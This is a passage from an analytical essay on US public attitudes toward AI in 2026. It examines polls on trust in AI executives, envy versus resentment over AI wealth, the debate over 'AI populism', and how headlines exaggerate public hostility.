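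TechSpot reports that 19% trusted Karp and 21% trusted Thiel. For each man, the shares who did and didn't trust him add up to exactly 100%, so the results show no one as "not sure", an answer that should have been available to young people who had never heard of Karp. Either the pollsters did not offer it, or the published percentages exclude the people who chose it or count them as distrustful.

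This matters most for less famous executives. Only 24% of the young adults trusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a lower share than for Musk or Altman. Yet half of American adults did not know who Amodei was when Verasight asked in April. If half of the young adults in the CNBC poll didn't know him either, and all of them answered "don't trust", then the other half split almost evenly, with 24% of the whole sample trusting him and 26% not. The true split could be quite different, but the poll's results don't show how many of the people who answered "don't trust" knew who he was.

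Musk's result is easier to interpret because almost everyone knows who he is. In the Pew survey that Sakla described, 54% of adults already had an unfavourable view of him in February 2025. His 70% probably reflects distrust of Musk himself, though the poll asked only about AI, and someone could doubt his judgement on AI but admire his work on rockets.

Karp and Thiel may have done worst for reasons that have little to do with how AI works. TechSpot notes that Palantir has helped US immigration authorities find people to deport and has supplied military technology to the Pentagon and Israel. Respondents might have judged Karp's trustworthiness by whether they supported those policies, with opponents saying "don't trust" to register disagreement.

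### Trust in businesses that use AI

Gallup and Bentley University ask about businesses that use AI, which include banks and supermarkets as well as technology companies. In May 2026, 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

Trust fell faster among young adults, with Gallup finding a drop from 30% to 20% in a year among those aged 18 to 29. The share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. This is consistent with other evidence that young Americans have become more negative about AI.

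Worry about jobs is again a plausible reason. In the same survey, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Young adults also apply for jobs at the businesses they were judging, and a graduate who thinks employers will use AI to avoid hiring her has a reason to call that irresponsible. But respondents weren't asked why they distrusted businesses, so the two trends may have separate causes.

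Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) compared more kinds of users. It subtracted the share of people who said that each could not be trusted to use AI responsibly from the share who said it could. Some of the scores were:

| | Net trust to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| The federal government | −28 |
| Social media platforms | −23 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
| AI companies | −14 |
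| Your employer | −6 |
| Your family members | +7 |
| Yourself | +16 |

AI companies did slightly better than large technology companies here, although in Blue Rose's survey the companies that specialise in AI were far less popular than Google and Amazon. Respondents may have assumed that AI companies know how to use their own technology, whether or not they liked those companies. The phrase "AI companies" is also vague and can make people think of a chatbot, while "xAI" is likely to remind them of Musk.

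### Distrust without hatred

Distrust may have little to do with hostility. "Yourself" scored only +16, and trust in family members was also far from universal, but few respondents can have been expressing hatred of themselves or their families. They were predicting how someone would behave with a powerful and unfamiliar tool.

Distrust of a company can be the same sort of prediction, based on its past conduct. If Ruth's chatbot company has changed its privacy rules twice without telling her, she has good reason to expect a third time. She can expect this without being angry, and she could change her mind if the company kept its word for a few years or if regulators started checking. Her school district requires two signatures on every large check, including the ones she prepares, and she doesn't take the rule as a sign of hostility from the superintendent.

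Widespread distrust of a company doesn't show how many people hate it, because people who hate a company will almost certainly distrust it, but others can distrust it without hating it. The 67% who had little or no confidence in technology leaders in Pew's survey could include many people who want those leaders ruined, or they could mainly be people like Ruth, who feel distrust without hatred. A higher figure would show only that more people expected bad behaviour.

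Knowing why people distrust a company would be more informative. A person might expect a company to break its promises because it is careless, puts profit first or wants to harm people like her. Only the last reason involves the malice that Fischer and colleagues associate with hatred. Pollsters who measure trust rarely ask people for their reason, though they could do so with a single follow-up question.

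Many people who distrust the industry are satisfied customers. In the survey that the Little Tech Association commissioned, 72% of respondents had used AI in the past three months, and more than three in five of those described a positive experience. Fewer than one in five respondents trusted Big Tech to manage the technology, Axios reported. At least 23% of the whole sample therefore had a good experience with AI but did not trust Big Tech to manage it. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* describes an earlier example from the pandemic, when people came to depend on technology companies for work and school while their confidence in those companies fell.

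### Why people distrust the industry

Some executives accept that the public distrusts them but disagree with their critics about the cause. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams. He thought that ordinary people distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that "go back decades", and that AI was only the latest example. He doubted that public relations could help and said that "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might.

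Russell Brandom, the AI editor of the news site TechCrunch, put more of the blame on technology executives. Zuckerberg had promised in an essay that Meta's AI would put power in people's hands. Brandom responded that social media had already taught people to distrust such promises, and that the essay itself showed how executives had lost the public's trust. Meta had recently been ordered to pay nearly $1 billion over its products' harms to children and teenagers.

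Gallup's figures support part of Amodei's account. Of the 14 institutions Gallup has rated every year since 1993, 12 are at or near their lowest levels of public confidence. But average confidence in those institutions was 27% in both 2022 and 2026, so a general loss of faith can't easily explain why confidence in large technology companies reached a new low in 2026. It is an even weaker explanation for the 9-point rise in the share of people with very little or no confidence in those companies, because no other institution had a comparable rise. Something about the technology industry must have changed, or people must have noticed something about it that they had previously ignored.

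That doesn't prove Brandom right. People could lose confidence in a company that had done nothing wrong because they fear losing their jobs to AI, or because its leaders are friends with an unpopular president. Brandom also wrote that Facebook was unpopular with the American public, but 62% of Blue Rose's respondents had a favourable opinion of it. His argument better explains why people distrust companies they barely know. Someone who has never heard of Amodei may remember what other technology executives promised and assume that he will be no different. This is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but it is little evidence of what Amodei has done.

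The explanation may also differ by country. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide but rose in China, according to an annual survey by Edelman, a public relations firm. Chinese companies are also developing AI quickly, so rapid progress in AI does not reduce trust everywhere.

Amodei's suggestion about cancer assumes that people would change their minds if AI companies did something good enough. That is plausible if most people distrust the companies, and much less so if they hate them. But a cure would mainly show that the companies are capable. People who expect the owners to keep most of the benefits would still want to know what the treatment cost and who could get it.

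## Wealth concentration, resentment and envy

People who expect the owners of AI companies to keep most of the benefits may feel resentment or envy. Resentment is anger at an advantage or injury that a person believes is unjust. Envy is pain at another's advantage, whether or not it seems unjust. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), the philosopher John Rawls described envy as hostility toward other people's greater advantages, even when those advantages take nothing away from us. Envious people want others to lose their advantage and will give up something of their own to bring that about. Resentful people have a moral complaint that unjust institutions or someone's wrongful conduct put others ahead of them, and Rawls held that they must be prepared to show how.

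Suppose Ruth, the Ohio bookkeeper, reads that the founder of the company behind the data center has become a billionaire. If she would like him to lose his fortune even if her own electricity bill went up as a result, she envies him. If she is angry because households are paying for the company's power lines, she feels resentment, and she can point to the charge on her bill. She may also feel neither, and just want a lower bill without caring how rich the founder is.

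People who call a complaint envy can dismiss it as the complainer's own problem, but if they call it resentment, they have to consider whether the injustice is real. Rawls noted that many conservative writers had attributed demands for equality to envy in order to discredit them. He replied that they must first show that the equality in question is unjust and would eventually make everyone worse off, including the poor.

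According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy*, a complaint counts as resentment if the person is making a moral judgement, whether or not that judgement is justified. If the company had paid for its own power lines, Ruth would still have felt resentment, but her complaint would have been mistaken.

Envious people often find a moral complaint to justify how they feel, which makes envy and moral objection hard to tell apart. The encyclopedia suggests checking whether people also oppose inequalities that favour themselves. Those who do are probably acting on principle, because people feel envy only about inequalities that favour someone else. An OpenAI employee who wants higher taxes on OpenAI shares, for example, would lose money if those taxes were introduced.

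Rawls thought envy was excusable when a person has so much less than others that the gap damages his self-respect, and nobody could reasonably expect him to feel differently. He expected hostile outbreaks of envy when people doubt their own worth, meet frequent and painful reminders of their position, and see nothing constructive they can do about it. A graduate who can't find work and keeps reading that AI will replace her could be in that situation.

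Most writers on envy since Aristotle have thought that people mainly envy those they compete with, not those far above them. If so, a graduate is more likely to envy a classmate with a job at an AI company than Sam Altman. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a friend at Berkeley had seen half her doctoral cohort decide to graduate early for such jobs.

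### How people see the rich

In the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues presented in 2002, people judge a social group by its warmth and its competence. Warmth is whether the group seems to mean well, and competence is whether it seems able to act on its intentions. Zitelmann (2020), in *Upward classism*, describes studies in which participants scored groups from 1 to 5 on each quality. They rated rich people highest for competence but low for warmth. According to *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems*, each combination tends to provoke different emotions:

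| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Admiration, pride | Envy, jealousy |
| Incompetent | Pity, sympathy | Contempt, disgust |

An AI executive who predicts that his product will eliminate millions of jobs could easily seem both competent and cold. Listeners who think he is competent have more reason to worry about the prediction.

Psychologists may be recording some resentment as envy in this research. The Chinese study *Lower class competence stereotypes of the upper class increase class conflict* found that people who saw the upper class as more competent also reported more class conflict, and that envy helped to explain the link. But the researchers had told participants that the upper class meant groups such as the children of officials, the children of the rich and coal bosses, who many people would think had got their money unfairly. The questions about envy also asked how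 most people in a class felt, not how the participants themselves felt.

Some people disapprove of great wealth for reasons that have little to do with their own position. USC Dornsife's *What we really think about the ultra-wealthy* describes a survey that asked more than 4,300 people in 20 countries whether having too much money is immoral. People with a strong moral aversion to excess and corruption were especially likely to disapprove. They could condemn a billionaire without wanting his money or believing he had cheated anyone.

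#### One billionaire or a group

People tend to be harder on the rich as a group than on one rich person. *Achievement Unlocked* (Lewis, 2021) summarises eight studies of this difference by Jesse Walker, Stephanie Tepper and Thomas Gilovich, with 2,800 participants in all. The British Psychological Society describes one experiment in which people who saw a *Forbes* cover showing one billionaire felt less anger than those who saw a cover showing seven.

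The researchers think that when people consider one person at the top, they tend to assume that person is talented and hard-working, and so deserves the money. According to Progressive Charlestown's *How inequality is expressed matters for policy views* (2021), people were also more likely to support wealth taxes when they thought about a group such as the top 1% than about a specific rich person.

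A pollster who asks about "tech billionaires" may therefore get angrier answers than one who asks about a single founder, but the effect probably depends on the founder. Two-thirds of Americans had an unfavourable view of Mark Zuckerberg in 2025, so naming him is unlikely to make people more tolerant of his wealth.

How much wealth people see around them may also matter. Nautilus describes an experiment in which researchers randomly made 1,440 American participants "rich" or "poor", showed each of them eight members of their group, and had them vote on a tax whose proceeds everyone would share equally. Poorer participants who saw more rich people supported redistribution more. They stood to gain from the tax, so they may simply have realised that there was more money to share.

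### Survey measures of envy

People seldom admit to envy, because it means admitting that they feel inferior. Rainer Zitelmann, an independent scholar in Germany, therefore measured it indirectly. In 2018, he commissioned surveys of at least 1,000 people each in the United States, Britain, Germany and France, and asked whether they agreed with three statements:

- It would be fair to raise taxes substantially for millionaires, even if the respondent gained nothing personally.
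- Managers' pay should fall drastically and employees should share the money, even if each got only a few dollars more a month.
- When a millionaire loses a lot of money on a risky business decision, it "serves him right".

Zitelmann classed people who agreed with two or three of these statements as "social enviers" and people who agreed with none as "non-enviers". His "Social Envy Coefficient" is the ratio of enviers to non-enviers, so a value above 1 means that enviers outnumber non-enviers.

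| | Agreed with higher taxes for millionaires (%) | Social enviers (%) | Social Envy Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 20 | 0.42 |
| Britain | 50 | 18 | 0.37 |
| Germany | 65 | 33 | 0.97 |
| France | 63 | 34 | 1.26 |

This measure's main problem is that two of its three statements describe policies. Someone who thinks that millionaires pay too little tax and that managers earn too much will count as an envier even if they wish no harm on anyone. The tax statement includes the word "fair", so people who agree with it are expressing a view about justice. Zitelmann added the condition about not benefiting personally to rule out self-interest, but that doesn't leave envy as the only motive. A person may support a tax that will never benefit her because she wants it to fund a hospital for other people.

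Zitelmann defends the measure by pointing out that enviers had a much worse opinion of rich people in general. Of the 25 traits they mentioned most often, 23 were negative. This is good evidence that the three statements identify people who think badly of the rich, but it is not evidence of envy in particular, because people who resent the rich would think badly of them too.

In *Attitudes to wealth in seven countries*, Zitelmann (2021) added Italy, Spain and Sweden and asked which kinds of people deserve to be rich. In most countries, enviers begrudged lottery winners their money far less than non-enviers did. He takes this as a sign of envy, because another person's luck doesn't make anyone feel like a failure. Resentment would explain it just as well, because a lottery winner has taken nothing from anyone and everybody with a ticket had the same chance.

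In all seven countries, people thought entrepreneurs and the self-employed deserved to be rich the most and bankers the least. These differences would be surprising if people objected only to others having more than they did. The founders of AI companies are entrepreneurs, so people should see their wealth as more deserved, unless they believe it came from taking other people's work or jobs.

### Who people expect to gain from AI

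In a poll by the Milken Institute, a think tank, and the Harris Poll, 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers (Fortune, May 2026). The poll does not show that workers thought this difference was unjust. Business leaders also tend to have more savings and safer incomes, so they might have been more optimistic even without AI.

Some people in the AI industry also expect most of the gains to go to a small group. Sun told 80,000 Hours that the AI community spreads the belief that people without shares in the leading companies will lose their economic leverage. When she interviewed researchers at the main AI companies, almost all of them had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. Sun also said that talk of a "permanent underclass" was partly a joke, and informal interviews can't show how common such beliefs are. They do show that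 workers who expect to lose out are drawing on views from inside the industry as well as from its critics.

#### Giving the public half of AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the biggest AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests on the public's behalf. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that AI is built on the work of millions of people, including their articles, emails and tweets. This is an argument about justice, so people who are angry at AI companies because they accept it feel resentment. A defender of the companies would have to explain why the people who supplied this work have no claim on the profits.

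Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump and OpenAI had a voluntary alternative, under which companies would donate a stake that some industry sources put at 1% to 5%. Supporters of some public stake in AI therefore had very different opinions of the industry, and they included one of its largest companies.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the results of a survey of 1,690 US adults in the second half of June. Verasight named no outside sponsor. It asked whether people supported a proposed law under which AI companies would have to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Respondents saw one of two versions at random, and only one of them named Sanders:

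| | Support without Sanders's name (%) | Support with Sanders's name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69 | 64 |
| Republicans | 59 | 48 |

The 5-point gap among all adults could be due to chance, because only about half the sample saw each version. Even so, nearly half of Republicans supported the plan when they knew it came from one of the most left-wing members of the Senate.

According to Webull, Sanders wrote on X that 69% of Americans supported "my bill". That figure came from respondents who had not seen his name. The headline of *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026) replaced "transfer" with the harsher "seizing". That word is defensible because the plan would be compulsory, but some people who approved of a transfer to the public might have hesitated over a seizure.

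Support for the fund does not prove that people resent AI companies. A person could want the fund as insurance against losing her job, or because she expects AI stocks to do well and would like a share. If Verasight's sample is comparable to NBC's, in which 46% of voters viewed AI negatively, at least 23% of Americans support the fund without viewing AI negatively.

The 69% may also be too high. In the same survey, 89% wanted AI companies to publish safety tests, 89% wanted independent reviews and 81% wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems, so some respondents may have got used to agreeing. Verasight's account of the question also mentions no argument against the plan. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists several, including property rights and the risk of discouraging investment.

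Answers to another question in the survey are better evidence of suspicion. When asked about regulations that AI companies propose, 43% of respondents thought the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they genuinely wanted to protect the public. Expecting a company to look after its own interests is a form of distrust, but people can distrust a company without resenting its wealth.

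### AI populism and the replies to it

Some writers argue that the hostility is mainly about the people who own and control AI. Sun's *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, April 2026) defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". In her account, AI populists think out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto an unwilling public in order to lay people off and surveil them. Whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are somewhat safer doesn't matter to them, because they object to the social change these products represent.

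Sun argues that Americans were already hostile to elites, and that young people in particular felt their opportunities were shrinking. AI executives then told them that the technology would take their jobs. In her account, most people know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what it builds, so they use whatever power they have, such as blocking a data center. She expects the conflict to get worse unless politicians agree on a plan that addresses people's fears and shares the gains.

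She supports this with conversations in Washington, violent incidents, Instagram reactions and historical comparisons, but not with a survey of what people believe. This evidence shows that AI populism exists among activists and some members of the public, but not how many of the people who tell pollsters they dislike AI are AI populists.

#### Is it just populism?

Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, thinks that what Sun calls "AI populism" is just populism. In a reply from May, quoted in Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he doubts that most people have formed a new worldview about AI. He thinks they see it as an extension of an economic system that was already unequal, and expect it to make that system more so. *A Seat on the Rocket Ship* summarizes his argument as saying that anger at AI is mostly anger at capitalism. On this account,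 students who boo AI at graduation ceremonies are objecting to an economy that was already unfair to them.

One part of this argument has some experimental support. Peters, Jetten and colleagues found that people more readily divide the world into "the haves" and "have nots" when economic inequality is greater. If Americans already think this way, they may well ask which group a new technology benefits. The experiments were not about AI, so they make Merchant's account more plausible but do not test it.

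Sun and Merchant disagree less than the reply suggests, because Sun also wrote that most people who now argue about AI care about how it affects their existing beliefs, not about the technology itself. Their remaining disagreement would matter if the AI industry shrank. If Merchant is right, the anger would move to another target, such as landlords or banks. But if many people have come to oppose AI as a project in its own right, some of them would still oppose it under other owners.

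#### Wealth or power

Josh Marshall, founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, puts more emphasis on power. In *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, published there, he asks how much of the opposition comes from "anti-oligarchic sentiment". A handful of extremely rich people are making the big decisions about a technology that they say will disrupt everyone's lives. Marshall suggests that AI has become a symbol of a society in which technology bosses decide things for their own benefit.

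A person can object to this arrangement without minding how rich the bosses are. Ruth might not care about the founder's billions but still be angry that he and the county commissioners agreed on the data center before anyone in her town heard of it. A tax on his fortune would not address that complaint, but a public fund that held voting shares in his company might.

Marshall is careful about his own theory, writing that an explanation can make logical sense and still have "at best a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment". Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, is much less cautious. In The New Daily's *Voters of all political persuasions loath 'Big Tech' billionaires* (2026), he writes that "America hates the billionaire barons". Most of his article describes what the billionaires have done, including their political donations and the favours he says they received in return.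 People might resent the billionaires for these actions, but the actions aren't evidence of how many people know about them or feel resentful.

### Explanations that need no resentment of wealth

People can have a low opinion of AI without thinking about who gets rich from it. The economist Paul Krugman gives five explanations for the backlash in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, and four of them do not depend on wealth:

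- **Jobs.** AI executives predicted mass unemployment, partly to impress investors, and people believed them. Dario Amodei, for example, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.
- **Compulsory use.** Employers require their staff to use AI, and Google has put it into its search engine without a simple way to turn it off.
- **Data centers.** They take up land, use electricity and water, and can pollute the air. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14% would support one.
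- **Lost trust.** The public had turned against technology companies before ChatGPT appeared, because of the harm done by social media and the declining quality of many products.

Krugman gives five explanations for hostility toward AI, which he considers compatible. The fifth is that people associate AI with technology oligarchs and expect it to concentrate wealth further. His evidence is that most Americans want the government to reduce inequality. This makes resentment of AI's owners plausible, but it isn't evidence that people were thinking about inequality when they judged AI.

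The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, whom Sun quotes, thinks people's attitudes to a technology depend on what it does to their incomes. The telescope let astronomers do something new and put few people out of work, so it met little resistance for that reason. The power loom did the work of hand-loom weavers, who opposed it because they needed the money, and their opposition would have made sense even if the mill owners had been poor.

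One grievance can contain both kinds of motive. If Ruth's school district replaced her with software, she would be upset about losing her salary, whoever owned the software. If she then learned that the superintendent had received a bonus for the savings, she would probably feel resentment too. A poll that recorded her only as "worried about jobs" or only as "angry about inequality" would miss one of these feelings.

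Even anger about being made to use AI may be resentment in Rawls's sense, since people may think an employer has no right to impose a chatbot on them. But this resentment is about being forced, not about wealth, so a worker at a charity could feel it too.

### Testing the explanations

The most direct test would compare people's opinions of AI with their incomes, views of inequality and distrust of elites. Verasight's survey covers a small part of this, and found that support for the stock transfer was largely even across income and education levels. Zitelmann found that lower earners scored higher on his envy measure in most countries. If envy of the rich were the main reason for supporting the transfer, poorer people should therefore have supported it more.

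An even result across income levels is compatible with resentment, because well-paid people can also think that AI's profits belong partly to the public. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* reviews research on why people tolerate inequality and concludes that beliefs about fairness, responsibility and opportunity matter more than material self-interest alone. But the Verasight question was about a policy, so the result shows little about how income relates to hostility toward AI.

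Other evidence tests the explanations indirectly and is inconclusive, but several results suggest that hostility to AI is more than hostility to the rich.

Young Americans were already critical of the rich in 2018. In Zitelmann's survey, 40% of those under 30 agreed that rich people are good at earning money but not usually decent, compared with 15% of those over 60. Yet in Pew's 2021 survey, adults under 30 were the age group least concerned about AI. Their concern rose sharply over the next five years. A low opinion of the rich can't explain that increase by itself, because young people held that opinion before they became wary of AI. That opinion could have started to matter once they connected AI with billionaires, or with their own chances of finding work.

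American wealth was already highly concentrated in 2015, and several technology founders were among the richest people in the world. In a Pew survey from that year, which Krugman cites, 71% of Americans said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% said they had a negative one. Large fortunes were evidently not enough to turn people against the industry, so something else had to change, such as the companies' conduct, what people knew about it or how they expected it to affect them.

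Americans scored low on Zitelmann's measure of envy but have fairly negative views of AI. People in China are more positive about AI, although their measured envy of the rich is similar to that of Germans, according to IEA's *Only 19 per cent of Brits think it’s important to be rich*. So the measure is a poor guide to which countries dislike AI. Precariat Musings, which is written anonymously, argues that Chinese people expect their leaders to share the benefits because living standards have risen so much since 1979, while workers in English-speaking countries have learned to expect that theirs won't. If so, distrust matters more than envy. Comparing a few countries can't establish this, since they also differ in censorship, economic growth and much else.

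In Gallup's survey of young Americans, anger about AI was far more common among those who never used it than among daily users. This suggests that many people's feelings about AI depend on whether it is useful to them, which we wouldn't expect if most critics were AI populists of the kind Sun describes. However, some people may avoid AI because they are angry about it.

Concern about jobs doesn't easily explain why Americans aged 50 to 64 became less concerned about AI even as more of them expected job losses. Wealth concentration doesn't explain every group's views either, and the relative importance of the two probably varies from person to person.

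### What an experiment could add

Suppose a survey found that 65% of Americans who consider the country's wealth gap unjust dislike AI, compared with 40% of those who don't. That strong relationship would have at least three possible explanations. Resentment of the rich could make people dislike AI. Fear of AI could make people notice who owns it and resent them. Or something else, such as losing a job or supporting the Democrats, could make people more likely to hold both views. Adjusting for income and party would help test the third explanation, but would not show whether resentment or dislike of AI came first.

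An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing who gains from AI while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have done something similar with immigration. In *Relative Deprivation and Relative Wealth Enhances Anti-Immigrant Sentiments*, participants joined a poor, moderately wealthy or richer group in an imaginary society. Some expected the society to become more unequal, and others more equal. All three groups were more opposed to immigration when they expected more inequality.

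Researchers could ask people to read about an AI system that will do a quarter of the country's office work. Everyone would read the same facts about layoffs, electricity use and how well the system works. A randomly chosen half would read that the profits will go to the founders and a few investors, and the other half that a public fund will pay the profits out equally to every adult. Participants would then rate AI, say how angry they felt and decide whether to use an AI tool for a small task.

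If people liked AI equally well in both versions, wealth distribution would probably not be a major cause of their dislike. If those who read about the founders liked AI much less than the others, they might feel resentment or envy, or they might simply want the payment from the fund. The researchers could rule out the last motive by telling some participants that the fund would pay only people in another state.

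Separating resentment from envy would take two more changes. The researchers could vary whether the founders paid the people whose work trained the system or took that work without permission. Resentment should depend heavily on how the founders got rich, while envy should depend mainly on the size of the fortune. The researchers could also let participants destroy part of the founders' wealth without helping anyone else. Choosing to do so would suggest envy or a wish to punish, and the researchers could then ask participants why they chose it.

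In the immigration study, participants who expected growing inequality also thought of themselves as wealthier, although the researchers had meant to change only their expectations about society. People who read about AI billionaires might likewise form new ideas about job losses or political corruption, so researchers would need to ask about those too. Since Americans already have some idea of who owns the AI companies, an experiment could show that ownership affects opinion without showing how much of the existing hostility it has caused.

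## How news and social media describe public feeling

Most people learn how the public feels about AI from headlines and social media posts rather than by reading the polls themselves. Both headlines and posts can make the public seem angrier than the polls do.

### Three poll results and their headlines

In March 2026, an NBC News poll found that 46% of voters felt negative about AI. Political Wire called voters "wary" and led with a different question from the same poll, about whether the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Gizmodo used "hate" in its headline and first sentence. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune, used "hate" in its headline, "strongly dislike" in its photo caption and "failed to win over most Americans" in its text.

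The mildest of these descriptions is the most accurate. "Hate" implies a strong feeling, but only 22% of voters felt "very negative". It also suggests that people in general feel this way, although more than half of the voters gave no negative answer. If having more negative than positive ratings counted as being hated, Angelo's figures would mean that Americans also hate the president and both main political parties. Only Pope Leo and Stephen Colbert had more positive than negative ratings.

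Many people use "hate" loosely, as students do when they say they hate tests. A reader who takes Fortune's headline that way won't be badly misled. Gizmodo's headline is harder to defend because it describes AI as more hated than ICE, although more than twice as many voters felt "very negative" about ICE.

In Gallup's survey of young Americans, 31% agreed that they felt angry about AI. The Walton Family Foundation, one of the survey's sponsors, announced the results in a press release titled *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026). Resentment implies a sense of injustice, which Gallup's question about anger did not mention. The word may well describe some of these young people, but it is a guess about why they are angry. The foundation also described them as feeling "outright anger", which is stronger than Gallup's "angry".

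Gallup titled its report on the survey *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*. Weekly use of AI had risen four percentage points to 51%. Gallup's title described this as steady, while the foundation's described it as stagnation. In the same press release, Gallup's Stephanie Marken said that young people were not "rejecting AI outright". The strongest word in the announcement therefore came from a sponsor, before any journalist had written about the survey. The foundation works on education, and the director of its education program called the results "a call to act".

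The third result changed the most in the reporting. CNBC's pollsters asked young adults whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, and most answered "don't trust" for every executive on the list. Wilkins reported this for the technology site Futurism under a headline about young people who hate AI chief executives "so passionately". A line beneath it said the executives were "deeply loathed", and the article called the figures "appalling approval ratings".

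NBC asked about feelings and Gallup asked about anger, but CNBC asked about trust. Trust is a prediction about someone's conduct, while "hate" is an emotion. "Passionately" also adds intensity, which the published answers, "trust" and "don't trust", don't measure. Wilkins also wrote that data centers were less unpopular than the executives, because only 60% of respondents wanted construction to slow down. He acknowledged that the different questions made comparison difficult, but they make it nearly meaningless, since a person can want fewer new data centers without disliking the existing ones. The headline "Most young Americans don't trust AI bosses to act responsibly" would have been accurate and still striking.

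### What a negative headline earns

Publishers have a financial reason to prefer negative headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) measured how negative wording affects clicks, using the archive of Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for each story and showed each visitor one at random. Because the story stayed the same, any consistent difference in clicks must have come from the headline.

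The archive holds 22,743 of these experiments. Robertson and colleagues analysed the 12,448 that met rules set in advance. These included 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

These percentages are relative to a low average click rate of 1.39% of the headlines people saw. One more negative word in a headline would raise that to about 1.42%, or about three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. A reader would be unlikely to notice the difference, but a publisher whose headlines get 10 million views would gain about 3,200 clicks at no cost.

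The experiments show that an editor who watched click rates would learn to write more negative headlines, even without having any opinion about AI. They don't show that "hate" attracts more readers than "wary", because Robertson and colleagues counted negative words without measuring how strong each one was, and each of these could count as one negative word. Upworthy's visitors may also have differed from people who read Fortune. Nor can we tell from the experiments why an editor chose a particular word.

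Social media can strengthen this incentive. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) extends the finding from clicking to sharing. People who get their news from friends' posts would therefore see a more negative selection of articles than publishers produced, and journalists who want their work to spread have another reason to write negative articles.

### The tone of technology and AI news

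Journalists were writing critically about technology companies well before the AI headlines of 2026. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who dates the techlash to 2017, used a media-monitoring tool to collect more than a quarter of a million articles on technology. For each year, she identified when coverage of the big companies peaked and which stories caused the peaks. She explained her method in Emerald Publishing's podcast *Understanding the Techlash era*.

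In a typical year before 2017, the biggest peaks in technology coverage came from product launches and business news. Fines, failures and breaches of privacy got much less coverage. In 2017 the biggest stories were scandals. *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash*, published in Techdirt, describes how flattering articles about products gave way to investigations of business practices, which caught the companies' press officers off guard. In interviews, technology journalists and public relations executives traced the change to the 2016 election and social media's part in it.

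News coverage can change without a change in public feeling. Weiss-Blatt told Emerald Publishing that "media and politicians", rather than users, were responsible for most of the backlash. But Gallup's ratings of the computer and internet industries fell in 2018, the year after the coverage changed. The coverage may have influenced people, or the public and journalists may have reacted to the same scandals.

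The change may also have been less sudden than the word "techlash" suggests. Helles and Lomborg's *Techlash or tech change?* analysed Danish coverage of Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook. The public's view of both changed dramatically with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but media portrayals had been changing for years. This and Weiss-Blatt's finding could both be true even of the same country, because her method picks out the biggest stories of each year, and those can switch abruptly from launches to scandals while the tone of ordinary articles shifts slowly.

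Research on the tone of AI news has produced mixed results. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) summarises the earlier work. Fast and Horvitz found that discussion of AI had become much more optimistic since 2010. Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in *New York Times* coverage from 1956 to 2018, or in a broader sample from 2017 and 2018. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage became gradually more negative during the 2010s.

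The 2024 study compared the semantic frames of articles from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Semantic frames are the kinds of situation that words bring to mind. "Threat" and "protect", for example, both suggest danger, though only "threat" is unpleasant. The study found that coverage of AI increased massively after the release and became more cautious, "even alarmist". But *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which covers articles from around the world published from 2018 to November 2023, found a mostly neutral to positive tone, with more reserve in articles on regulation and security.

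The most recent of these studies, *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is about health. It started with 62,783 items that mentioned both health and language models, the technology behind chatbots, and used a language model to help remove irrelevant ones. This left 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024. Their tone was generally positive and became more so over time. Few discussed risks thoroughly, and the risks they mentioned were mostly about inaccurate information. Health is one of the uses of AI that Americans view less negatively, so coverage of jobs or data centers could easily have a different tone.

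These results conflict less than they seem to. A journalist can warn about a danger in neutral language, and the article would then count as a warning in a study of frames but as neutral in a study of sentiment. All of the studies end before 2026, so none can show whether reporters helped create that year's "hate wave". They also measure how journalists describe AI rather than how they describe public opinion of it, and a reporter who likes AI could still exaggerate how many people hate it.

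### How software scores sentiment

Nobody can read a quarter of a million articles, so researchers use software to score their tone. The simplest programs count the words in a text that appear on a list of positive words and on a list of negative words, subtract the negative count from the positive count, and divide the result by the total number of words.

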